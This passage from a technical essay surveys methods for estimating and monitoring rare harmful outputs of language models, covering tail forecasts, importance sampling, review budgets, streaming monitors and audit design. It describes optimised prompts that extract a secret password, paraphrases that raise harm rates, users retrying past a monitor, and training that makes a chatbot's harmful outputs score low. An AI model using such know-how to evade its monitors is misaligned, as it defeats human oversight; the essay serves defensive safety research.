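$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\,\bigl[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N\bigr].$$

Suppose that one constructed query in 10,000 uses a new disguise for a request for poison, and that the model nearly always complies. A set of 1,000 evaluation queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while 100,000 deployment queries would contain about ten. If the evaluation set misses the disguise, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. The forecast may be accurate for those queries, but it contains no information about the disguise. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about 30,000 evaluation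 queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate the size of this error with a small language model that had to keep a password secret. Nearly all the prompts asking for the password were of moderate difficulty, but a few contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract it. In one example, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to a 35% probability of revealing the password, but the actual probability was 93%. A generalised Pareto distribution with a free shape parameter would not have helped, because it too would be fitted only to the ordinary prompts.

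Their own remedy changes the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error, so that its failures become more predictable. An early version often achieved this by making the model fail more, so they blocked every update that would increase the risk on any prompt. With this safeguard, the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt fell by a factor of about 60 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only about 1.4 in one with 8 billion. The training data also contained optimised prompts for other passwords, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for a type of failure the developer has never seen.

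### Asking the same query 10,000 times

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling because of its cost. Angell and colleagues used it to measure how often safety-trained models answer plainly harmful queries. They generated 10,000 answers from each of five models to each of 313 queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without using jailbreaks. The table compares these results with those from a single answer per query, generated by always picking the most probable next word.

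| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one attempt | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 74% is the share of queries that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. Testing each query once is still misleading, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but are ten points apart in the second.

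One judge, a small language model trained for this benchmark, classifies answers as harmful or harmless, so its mistakes affect every figure. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never answered harmfully would still appear to do so at least once in 10,000 attempts for 63% of the queries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. The corrections described earlier for a judge's known error rates would work here only if those rates were accurate to a few in 100,000.

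### Sampling from a more harm-prone version

Sampling ten thousand answers per query takes too much compute for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample answers from a more harm-prone version of the model, then reweight them to estimate how often the original model would give harmful answers.

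Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$ to the query, and $q(x)$ the probability that the harm-prone version gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ answers from the harm-prone version, the estimated probability of harm for the original model is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model answers a constructed query harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, the harm-prone version does so half the time, and every harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the harm-prone version. Of 500 answers sampled from the harm-prone version, about 250 are harmful, and each has a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500 = 0.0001, the original model's true rate. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of producing any harmful answers.

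This works if the harm-prone version gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. Suppose instead that half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the harm-prone version gives only once in 10,000 attempts. About 95% of the time, a sample of 500 contains none of these, and the estimate is around 0.00005, half the true value. The other 5% of the time, it usually contains one, with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is about ten times too high. The estimates are right on average, but nearly all of them are too low, and nobody could tell this from the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum likewise object that the altered model has to cover every way failures occur, and that building one generally requires the knowledge the method is supposed to provide.

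Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling overall. In their tests, estimates from 1,000 reweighted answers mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The method also did at least as well as ordinary sampling at estimating how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer. Reweighting an answer requires its probability under both versions of the model, and Angell and colleagues build the harm-prone version from the model's weights. Someone who can only send queries to a commercial chatbot therefore can't use the method as it stands.

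The agreement is informative only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out queries with no harmful answer among 10,000 ordinary answers, which excluded 82% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm that. The same judge scored both sets of answers, so its errors would not show up as disagreement.

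A low probability of harm for one wording of a query also does little to predict the probability for another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. The paraphrases generally kept the harmful meaning and used no tricks to get past refusals, yet the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst paraphrase. Operators therefore need the distribution of this probability across many wordings, not only its value for one.

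If $F(t)$ is the share of queries whose probability of harm is at most $t$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $t$ is $1 - F(t)^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from a sample of 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst case among the rest. This was easier than the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, because the rest were only about twice as numerous as the sample. By their description, Angell and colleagues also split the paraphrases at random, so almost every paraphrase outside the sample had other versions of the same query in it.

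### Bounds without assumptions about the tail

A developer can also avoid extrapolation entirely and ask what the samples guarantee. If $n$ independent answers to a query contain no harmful one, the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 harmless answers, this bound is 0.03%. If users sent that query a million times a day, the model could still give up to about 300 harmful answers a day. A bound of one in a million requires about three million harmless answers to the same query. The formula also works for queries drawn at random from real traffic with one answer each, in which case it bounds the overall rate of harmful answers. It requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it does require that the judge misses no harmful answers and that future queries resemble the sampled ones.

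Reweighted answers don't provide such a bound unless the weights are limited, because a kind of answer missing from the sample could have a very large weight. Any estimate below $3/n$ therefore depends on assuming either that the tail continues in a straight line or that the harm-prone version covers every kind of harmful answer.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, is looking for ways to estimate such probabilities without first sampling a failure. This would help most with failures that are too rare to sample and too unfamiliar for anyone to build a model that produces them. The work is still at an early stage. A 2024 study from this programme by Wu and Hilton, described by Jones and colleagues, estimated how often a language model would produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) across artificially generated prompts, when the model always picks its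 most probable token. It is easy to check with certainty whether a token appears, but deciding whether a long answer is harmful takes a human or a judge, so an estimate made without sampling would also need some way to represent that judgement.

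## Monitoring rare harmful outputs

An operator with a calibrated estimate for every output can use these estimates to decide which outputs people should read. The simplest rule is to send an output to human review when its estimated 0.99-quantile of severity exceeds a limit, such as 50.

A constructed example compares two outputs, a crude joke and a chemistry answer. Among outputs with the same scores as the joke, half have severity 20 and the rest have 0, so the mean is 10 and the 0.99-quantile is 20. Among outputs with the same scores as the chemistry answer, one in 16 has severity 80 and the rest have 0, so the mean is 5 and the 0.99-quantile is 80. The rule sends only the chemistry answer to review, while a ranking by average severity would put the joke first.

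The better choice depends on what the operator wants from the reviews. Reading 1,600 outputs like the joke would turn up 800 with severity 20, for a total severity of 16,000, while reading 1,600 like the chemistry answer would turn up 100 with severity 80, for a total of 8,000. The jokes contain twice as much total severity, but an operator looking for poison recipes would find none among them.

### A budget of 2,000 reviews a day

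The rule doesn't limit how many outputs go to review. Suppose a chatbot writes a million outputs a day, people can review 2,000 of them, and the constructed traffic looks like this.

| Outputs | Number a day | Severity | Chance of severity above 50 | Mean severity | 0.99-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 983,000 | 60 in 0.01% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.01% | 0.006 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 10,000 | 90 in 2% of cases, otherwise 0 | 2% | 1.8 | 90 |
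| Fraud | 4,000 | 70 in 10% of cases, otherwise 0 | 10% | 7 | 70 |
| Insults | 2,000 | always 30 | 0% | 30 | 30 |
| Threats | 1,000 | 60 in 40% of cases, otherwise 0 | 40% | 24 | 60 |

The chemistry, fraud and threat outputs all exceed the limit of 50. They total 15,000 a day, more than seven times the budget, so the operator has to rank them.

| Ranked by | Outputs reviewed | Found above 50 | Found above 80 | Total severity found |
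|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99-quantile | 2,000 chemistry | 40 | 40 | 3,600 |
| Chance of severity above 50 | 1,000 threats, 1,000 fraud | 500 | 0 | 31,000 |
| Expected severity | 2,000 insults | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |

Ranking by the quantile works badly here. Picking 2,000 of the 15,000 outputs at random would find about 133 with severity above 50, more than three times as many as the ranking finds. The quantile doesn't reflect how far the chance of severe harm is above 1%, so an output with a 2% chance of severity 90 ranks above one with a 40% chance of severity 60.

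On average, the number of severe outputs that reviewers find is the sum of each output's probability of being severe, taken over the outputs they read. If they read 2,000 outputs, they will therefore find the largest number of severe ones, on average, by reading the 2,000 with the highest probabilities. For the same reason, ranking outputs by expected severity and reading from the top finds the most total severity on average.

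An output's 0.99 quantile of severity exceeds the limit of 50 exactly when its chance of severity above 50 is more than 1%. If too many outputs exceed the limit, an operator can raise it, which amounts to ranking outputs by the quantile, or keep it at 50 and lower the quantile level from 0.99, which amounts to ranking them by their probability of severity above 50. Lowering the level is usually the better way to meet a budget.

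The 1% cut-off makes sense when the loss from a missed severe output is 100 times the cost of a review, because at a probability of 1% the expected loss from skipping a review equals the cost of doing it. The budget of 2,000 raises the cut-off to 10%, which makes sense only if the loss is ten times the cost of a review. An operator who believes the ratio is 100 therefore has too few reviewers.

Ranking by expected severity sends every review to insults because three insults rated 30 count as much as one poison recipe rated 90. The operator can fix this by weighting each severity by the actual damage. Chemistry outputs would then rank above threats if an output rated 90 were more than 20 times as bad as one rated 60. This is probably the best rule in principle, but someone has to choose the weights, and the ranking depends heavily on them.

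OpenAI's grades in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* combine features of an expected value and an upper quantile. If the worst-case severity is moderate, the grade rises from low to high as the harm becomes more likely, much as an expected value would. If the worst-case severity is high, the grade is the highest available unless harm is extremely unlikely, which is closer to an upper quantile.

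Ranking by probability also requires good estimates of the probability. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports average calibration errors between 3.4 and 18.9 percentage points for eight moderation models on the WildGuardMix dataset. Even 3.4 points would be a large error near a 1% cut-off, although an average over the whole dataset doesn't show the error at that point. For a fixed budget, the order matters more than the exact values. In the same comparison, fine-tuning one model hardly changed its calibration error (12.1 points before and 11.9 after), but the chance that it ranked a random harmful item above a random harmless one rose from 83.5% to 93.4%.

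### The nearest evidence for the whole method

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no study that uses boosting to minimize a check loss on the scores of harm classifiers, though the searches could have missed work published elsewhere. Researchers have tested most parts of the method separately.

The boosting step is also used outside AI safety. *SafeWall* (2026) uses it to estimate the run times of computing jobs, which can be cut off before they finish if the estimate is too low. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a smoothed check loss at a high quantile level to estimate the best performance that language models can reach, but it uses S-shaped curves instead of boosted trees.

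Boosted trees also work well when harm is labeled yes or no. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the best boosted-tree model, trained on prompt embeddings, ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.0% of the time, compared with 98.4% for logistic regression. The test prompts resembled the training prompts, so the result doesn't show how the trees would handle a new kind of harm.

The closest match in form is a study of quality ratings. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicted human ratings of summaries and reasoning from the log-probabilities that a language model judge assigned to the ratings 1 to 5. It used conformalized quantile regression (CQR) to produce intervals that should contain 90% of the human ratings. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the intervals contained 91% to 97%, depending on the dataset and the quality rated. Boosted CQR intervals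 contained only 79% to 89%. A correct conformal adjustment reaches 90% on average, so the boosted version probably violated the conditions of the guarantee.

The plain version had good coverage partly because its intervals were wide. On the reasoning datasets, their average width was between 3.0 and 3.8 points on a scale where the lowest and highest ratings are 4 points apart, which made them nearly useless for deciding what to review.

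*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) extends this approach to three judges. It computes an interval for each judge, combines the endpoints in a weighted average, and recalibrates the result on a separate set of ratings. Judges that tend to agree with the others get more weight. That is reasonable for rating the quality of a summary, but for harm it could give little weight to the one classifier that recognises a disguised recipe. The recalibration set is also only a tenth of the data, or about 20 examples for each reasoning dataset, while a 0.99-quantile would need at least 99.

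*Beyond the Flag* (2026) combined several models' judgements of suicide risk in 516 posts into a severity level, using majority votes, fixed rules and a model as adjudicator. The combinations did not beat the best single model. However, none of them used human ratings to learn how to weight each signal, as boosting would, so the result is more a warning about simple combinations than about the method described here.

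Some newer classifiers return a graded risk level. The largest model in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which judges images as well as text, chose the correct level out of five 71.5% of the time and was at most one level off 96.6% of the time. Such grades could be better inputs to the quantile estimate than yes-or-no scores, but they can't replace it, because 3.4% were off by two or more levels and the 0.99-quantile depends on the worst 1% of outputs.

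The studies that measure or limit the tail of harm do so for a whole system. Abhishek and colleagues summarise each model's harm scores, *Prompt Risk Control* selects prompts, and Chen and colleagues choose one cut-off for all responses. None of them uses several classifier scores to estimate how severe the harm from a particular response could be.

### Raising an alarm while the model is still writing

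Human review can come too late, because the user may already have read the answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a text as the model generates it. After each step, a classifier estimates the probability that the text so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a fixed threshold, and the operator can then stop the answer or call in a reviewer.

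They choose the threshold on labelled calibration texts. If $k$ of $n$ safe texts would trigger an alarm at some step, the threshold is acceptable when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the highest tolerable false-alarm rate. The method takes the highest acceptable threshold, since a higher one catches more unsafe texts. With 1,000 safe texts and ε = 1%, at most nine of them may trigger an alarm. Like the conformal adjustment, this works on average over possible calibration sets, and a stricter version uses an upper confidence bound instead.

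Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two forms of e-valuator, a more complex monitor. It estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be for an unsafe text than for a safe one, and raises an alarm when this ratio is large enough. The tests covered mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot (the Anthropic Red Teaming data), and single answers from the FineHarm dataset.

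Every monitor kept false alarms within the target on both harm datasets, but on the mathematics problems, one form of e-valuator exceeded false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% for Mistral's solutions. The simple thresholds caught the most unsafe texts on FineHarm, while the other form of e-valuator caught the most in the red-teaming conversations. The thresholds raised their alarms earlier, after about half of an incorrect mathematical solution.

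The choice of classifier mattered more than the type of monitor. On FineHarm, where the classifier had been trained for this task, the monitors caught nearly all unsafe texts. On the red-teaming conversations, where the classifier was Llama Guard, they caught fewer than 80%. Schirmer and colleagues suggest combining several signals as future work, and estimating the quantile from five classifiers would be one way to do this. The operator would recompute the estimate after each step and stop the answer when the estimate passes a calibrated limit.

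Schirmer and colleagues list false-alarm targets from 5% to 50% for one experiment, which are far too high for the constructed chatbot. Even at 5%, its million daily outputs would produce about 50,000 false alarms, 25 times the review budget. The rate has to be below 0.2% to stay within the budget. Calibrating to that rate takes only 499 safe texts, which are easy to collect, but Schirmer and colleagues don't say how much harm the monitors would still catch at that rate.

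The same method can instead limit missed detections if it is calibrated on unsafe texts. E-valuator does not guarantee such a limit. If 20 of the 2,000 calibration outputs in the constructed example are unsafe, the threshold must catch all 20 to keep missed detections to 5%, because missing even one raises the bound to 2/21, or 9.5%. One unusual output could then force the threshold so high that the monitor flags most harmless traffic.

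### How many answers until an unsafe one

An operator can also ask how many times a model can answer the same prompt before it gives an unsafe answer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) estimates a lower bound on the number of answers up to and including the first unsafe one. The bound should be correct for at least 90% of new prompts.

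If each answer to a constructed prompt has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe answer comes after 1,000 answers on average, but has a 10% chance of coming within about the first 105. The highest 90% lower bound on the waiting time, which is its lower 10% quantile, is therefore 106 answers. A low bound marks a risky prompt. Davidov and colleagues suggest using this bound to set usage limits or to decide which prompts need stronger checks.

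Most prompts produce no unsafe answer within any practical number of attempts, so the waiting time, meaning the number of attempts until the first unsafe answer, is often unknown. The method first fits a quantile model to prompts with 500 answers each, then adjusts the model's level on separate calibration prompts. It randomly selects some of these calibration prompts and skips the rest. For each selected prompt, it generates answers up to a low estimated quantile of the waiting time, such as the 0.2-quantile. A prompt with a selection probability of $\pi$ gets a weight of $1/\pi$, so that it also represents similar prompts that were skipped.

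Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities that minimise the average weight within a fixed budget. Setting the derivatives to zero makes each prompt's probability proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers it needs. A prompt that needs four times as many answers as another is half as likely to be selected, as long as no probability reaches 1.

The evaluation used 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and about 30 million answers from a small Llama model. Coverage was close to 90% at every budget. Uncalibrated bounds were lower than necessary in this test and too high in a simulation. A simpler calibration method that ignored the prompts when dividing the budget gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

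Large weights weaken the guarantee. With 95% confidence, coverage can fall below the target by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\ln 20},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. With 20,000 prompts, this is 3 percentage points if every weight is 1 and 18 points if the largest is 10. Coverage in the experiments was much closer to the target than this worst case, but a target of 99% would leave little room for even a 3-point error.

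Unlike the simple calculation with a 0.1% chance, the guarantee doesn't require successive answers to the same prompt to be independent, so it can cover conversations in which the user reacts to earlier answers. But it requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. It also holds only on average over all prompts, so an operator who picks out the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume that 90% of those bounds are correct. The toxicity classifier Detoxify labelled which answers were unsafe, and its labels weren't checked against human ratings.

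### Harm that the model and its monitors both miss

A chatbot refuses many harmful requests, so a monitor is most valuable for the ones the chatbot answers. Standard tests give refused and answered requests equal weight. Suppose a chatbot refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests constructed for a test, and a monitor catches 90% of the refused requests but only 30% of the answered ones. The monitor's overall detection rate is 84%, but it misses 70 of the 100 requests the chatbot answers.

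In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that all seven monitors tested caught refused requests more often than answered ones. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the four text classifiers caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones, and the three monitors that use the model's internal activations showed similar gaps. On the set of requests that the model answered most often, the text classifiers caught 4% to 55% of the answered requests. Most monitors still scored well on the usual measure of ranking ability.

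Combining monitors helped little. Karne held each pair of monitors to the same 1% false-alarm rate. Flagging a request whenever either monitor flagged it was no better than using the best single monitor for any of the 21 pairs, and averaging the two monitors' scores was better for only one. In 15 of the pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Training one classifier on more varied examples worked better, raising its detection rate on answered requests from 24% to 89%.

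These monitors scored only the request. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, so Karne's figures probably overstate the problem for the constructed example, where people rate the severity of outputs. The figures still matter if some of the five base classifiers read only requests. The highest scores may then belong to requests that the chatbot nearly always refuses, and a refusal has severity 0. The most severe outputs could come from requests with middling scores. Boosted trees can learn this pattern from the ratings, as long as the developer doesn't force the estimate to rise with each classifier's score.

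Monitors that read a model's activations might avoid the problem if the model recognises harm internally but answers anyway. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this with 38 such monitors on 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They treated each model's own refusals as a detector, and set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused.

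Activations at the end of the user's request were largely independent of the model's decision to refuse, but monitors based on them detected fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did. In all 15 models, one published monitor of this kind, Latent Guard, ranked prompts less accurately than a simple classifier based on word counts. Monitors based on activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the refusals. However, that gain tracked the model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from unusually worded refusals that the automatic search for refusal phrases had counted as answers. A monitor that mostly detects when the model is about to refuse adds little when the model is about to answer.

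### Changes in traffic

Calibration on last month's outputs can fail this month in two ways. The mix of scores can change, for example because more users ask about chemistry, while outputs with the same scores are as severe as before. The severity of outputs with the same scores can also change, for example because a new version of the chatbot gives more detailed instructions.

A change in the mix of outputs is easier to correct. The developer can reweight the old calibration outputs to match how common their scores are now, which requires no new ratings. If chemistry outputs' share of traffic has doubled, each old chemistry output gets twice its previous weight. Reweighting can't correct for a change in how severe outputs with the same scores are, and it fails for kinds of outputs that the old data barely contain.

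Only new ratings can reveal a change in severity. In the constructed example, the operator could use 1,800 of the daily reviews for the highest-ranked outputs and 200 for outputs drawn at random from all traffic. If the estimates are right, about two of the 200 random outputs exceed them each day. If an update raised the exceedance rate to 3%, three days of random audits would contain about 18 exceedances instead of 6, enough for a test at the 5% level to detect the change about 97% of the time. An operator who repeats the test every few days needs a stricter cut-off to avoid frequent false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues mention confidence sequences, which remain valid no matter how often the operator checks them.

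The remedy is to recalibrate on recent audits, but this leaves a small sample. At 200 audits a day, collecting 2,000 calibration outputs takes ten days, so five days after an update, half of them still come from the old version. Using only the new version's outputs gives the required minimum of 99 within a day, but coverage is very uncertain with so few outputs.

### Ratings only for flagged outputs

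If people rate only the outputs with high estimated harm, the developer never learns about severe outputs with low estimates. Refitting the model on those ratings can make this worse, because they cover only traffic that the model already scores as dangerous.

Random audits avoid this by giving every output some chance of review. In the plan with 1,800 ranked and 200 random reviews, every top-ranked output is rated, and any other output has about a one in 5,000 chance of being rated. When refitting, the developer can give these ratings weights of 1 and 5,000 respectively, like the weights that Davidov and colleagues use. The weights are correct only if the chance of review is known in advance, which it isn't when reviewers pick whatever looks suspicious.

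The large weights make the fit unstable. One careless rating of 60 for a harmless output would count as 5,000 outputs, or 0.5% of a day's traffic, so a second check of every severe rating is even more important. The operator can also review some outputs just below the cut-off at an intermediate rate, so that fewer ratings need the full weight.

Audits are also slow to find rare harms. If the traffic contains 100 low-scoring, disguised poison recipes a day, 200 random daily audits have only a 2% chance of including one each day. On average, the audits would take about 50 days to find the first, and by then users would have received about 5,000.

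### Users and developers who react to the monitor

Some users try again when a monitor blocks an answer. Suppose 1,000 users each want a dangerous answer, and every attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the monitor. If each user tries once, about 100 succeed. If each makes up to 20 attempts, about 878 do. All of these answers have low harm scores, so the share of severe outputs among low-scoring traffic rises even though the monitor hasn't changed.

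Recalibrating on recent audits can raise the estimates for such outputs, but only after users have changed their behaviour. They may change it again afterwards, and no guarantee based on past data covers that. Limiting the number of attempts takes effect sooner. If the operator suspends an account after three blocked answers, the number of successful users falls to about 271. This can also suspend ordinary users, since someone who sends 500 harmless requests a month to a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate has an 88% chance of being blocked at least three times. The limit should therefore count blocked answers over a short period, and a person should review the account before suspending it.

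Developers can also undermine a monitor by training the chatbot to get low scores from it. Such training can change how severe outputs with given scores are, because it rewards anything that lowers the scores, including changes in wording that leave the harm intact. Choosing the lowest-scoring of several answers doesn't in itself have this effect.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 outputs a day that have severity 80 and high scores. Training turns half of them into refusals and the other half into low-scoring outputs that are just as harmful. The chatbot still writes 500 severe outputs a day, but none has a high score, so counting only high-scoring harmful outputs would make the training look completely successful. The 200 daily audits would find one of these 500 outputs about every ten days.

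The main safeguard is to keep at least one classifier, and all the random audits, out of training. The held-out classifier helps only if its errors differ from those of the classifiers used in training, because otherwise training lowers its scores as well. It gradually loses its independence if developers keep using its scores to choose between versions of the chatbot. Human ratings of random outputs are harder to game, although training can also produce answers whose harm the raters overlook.
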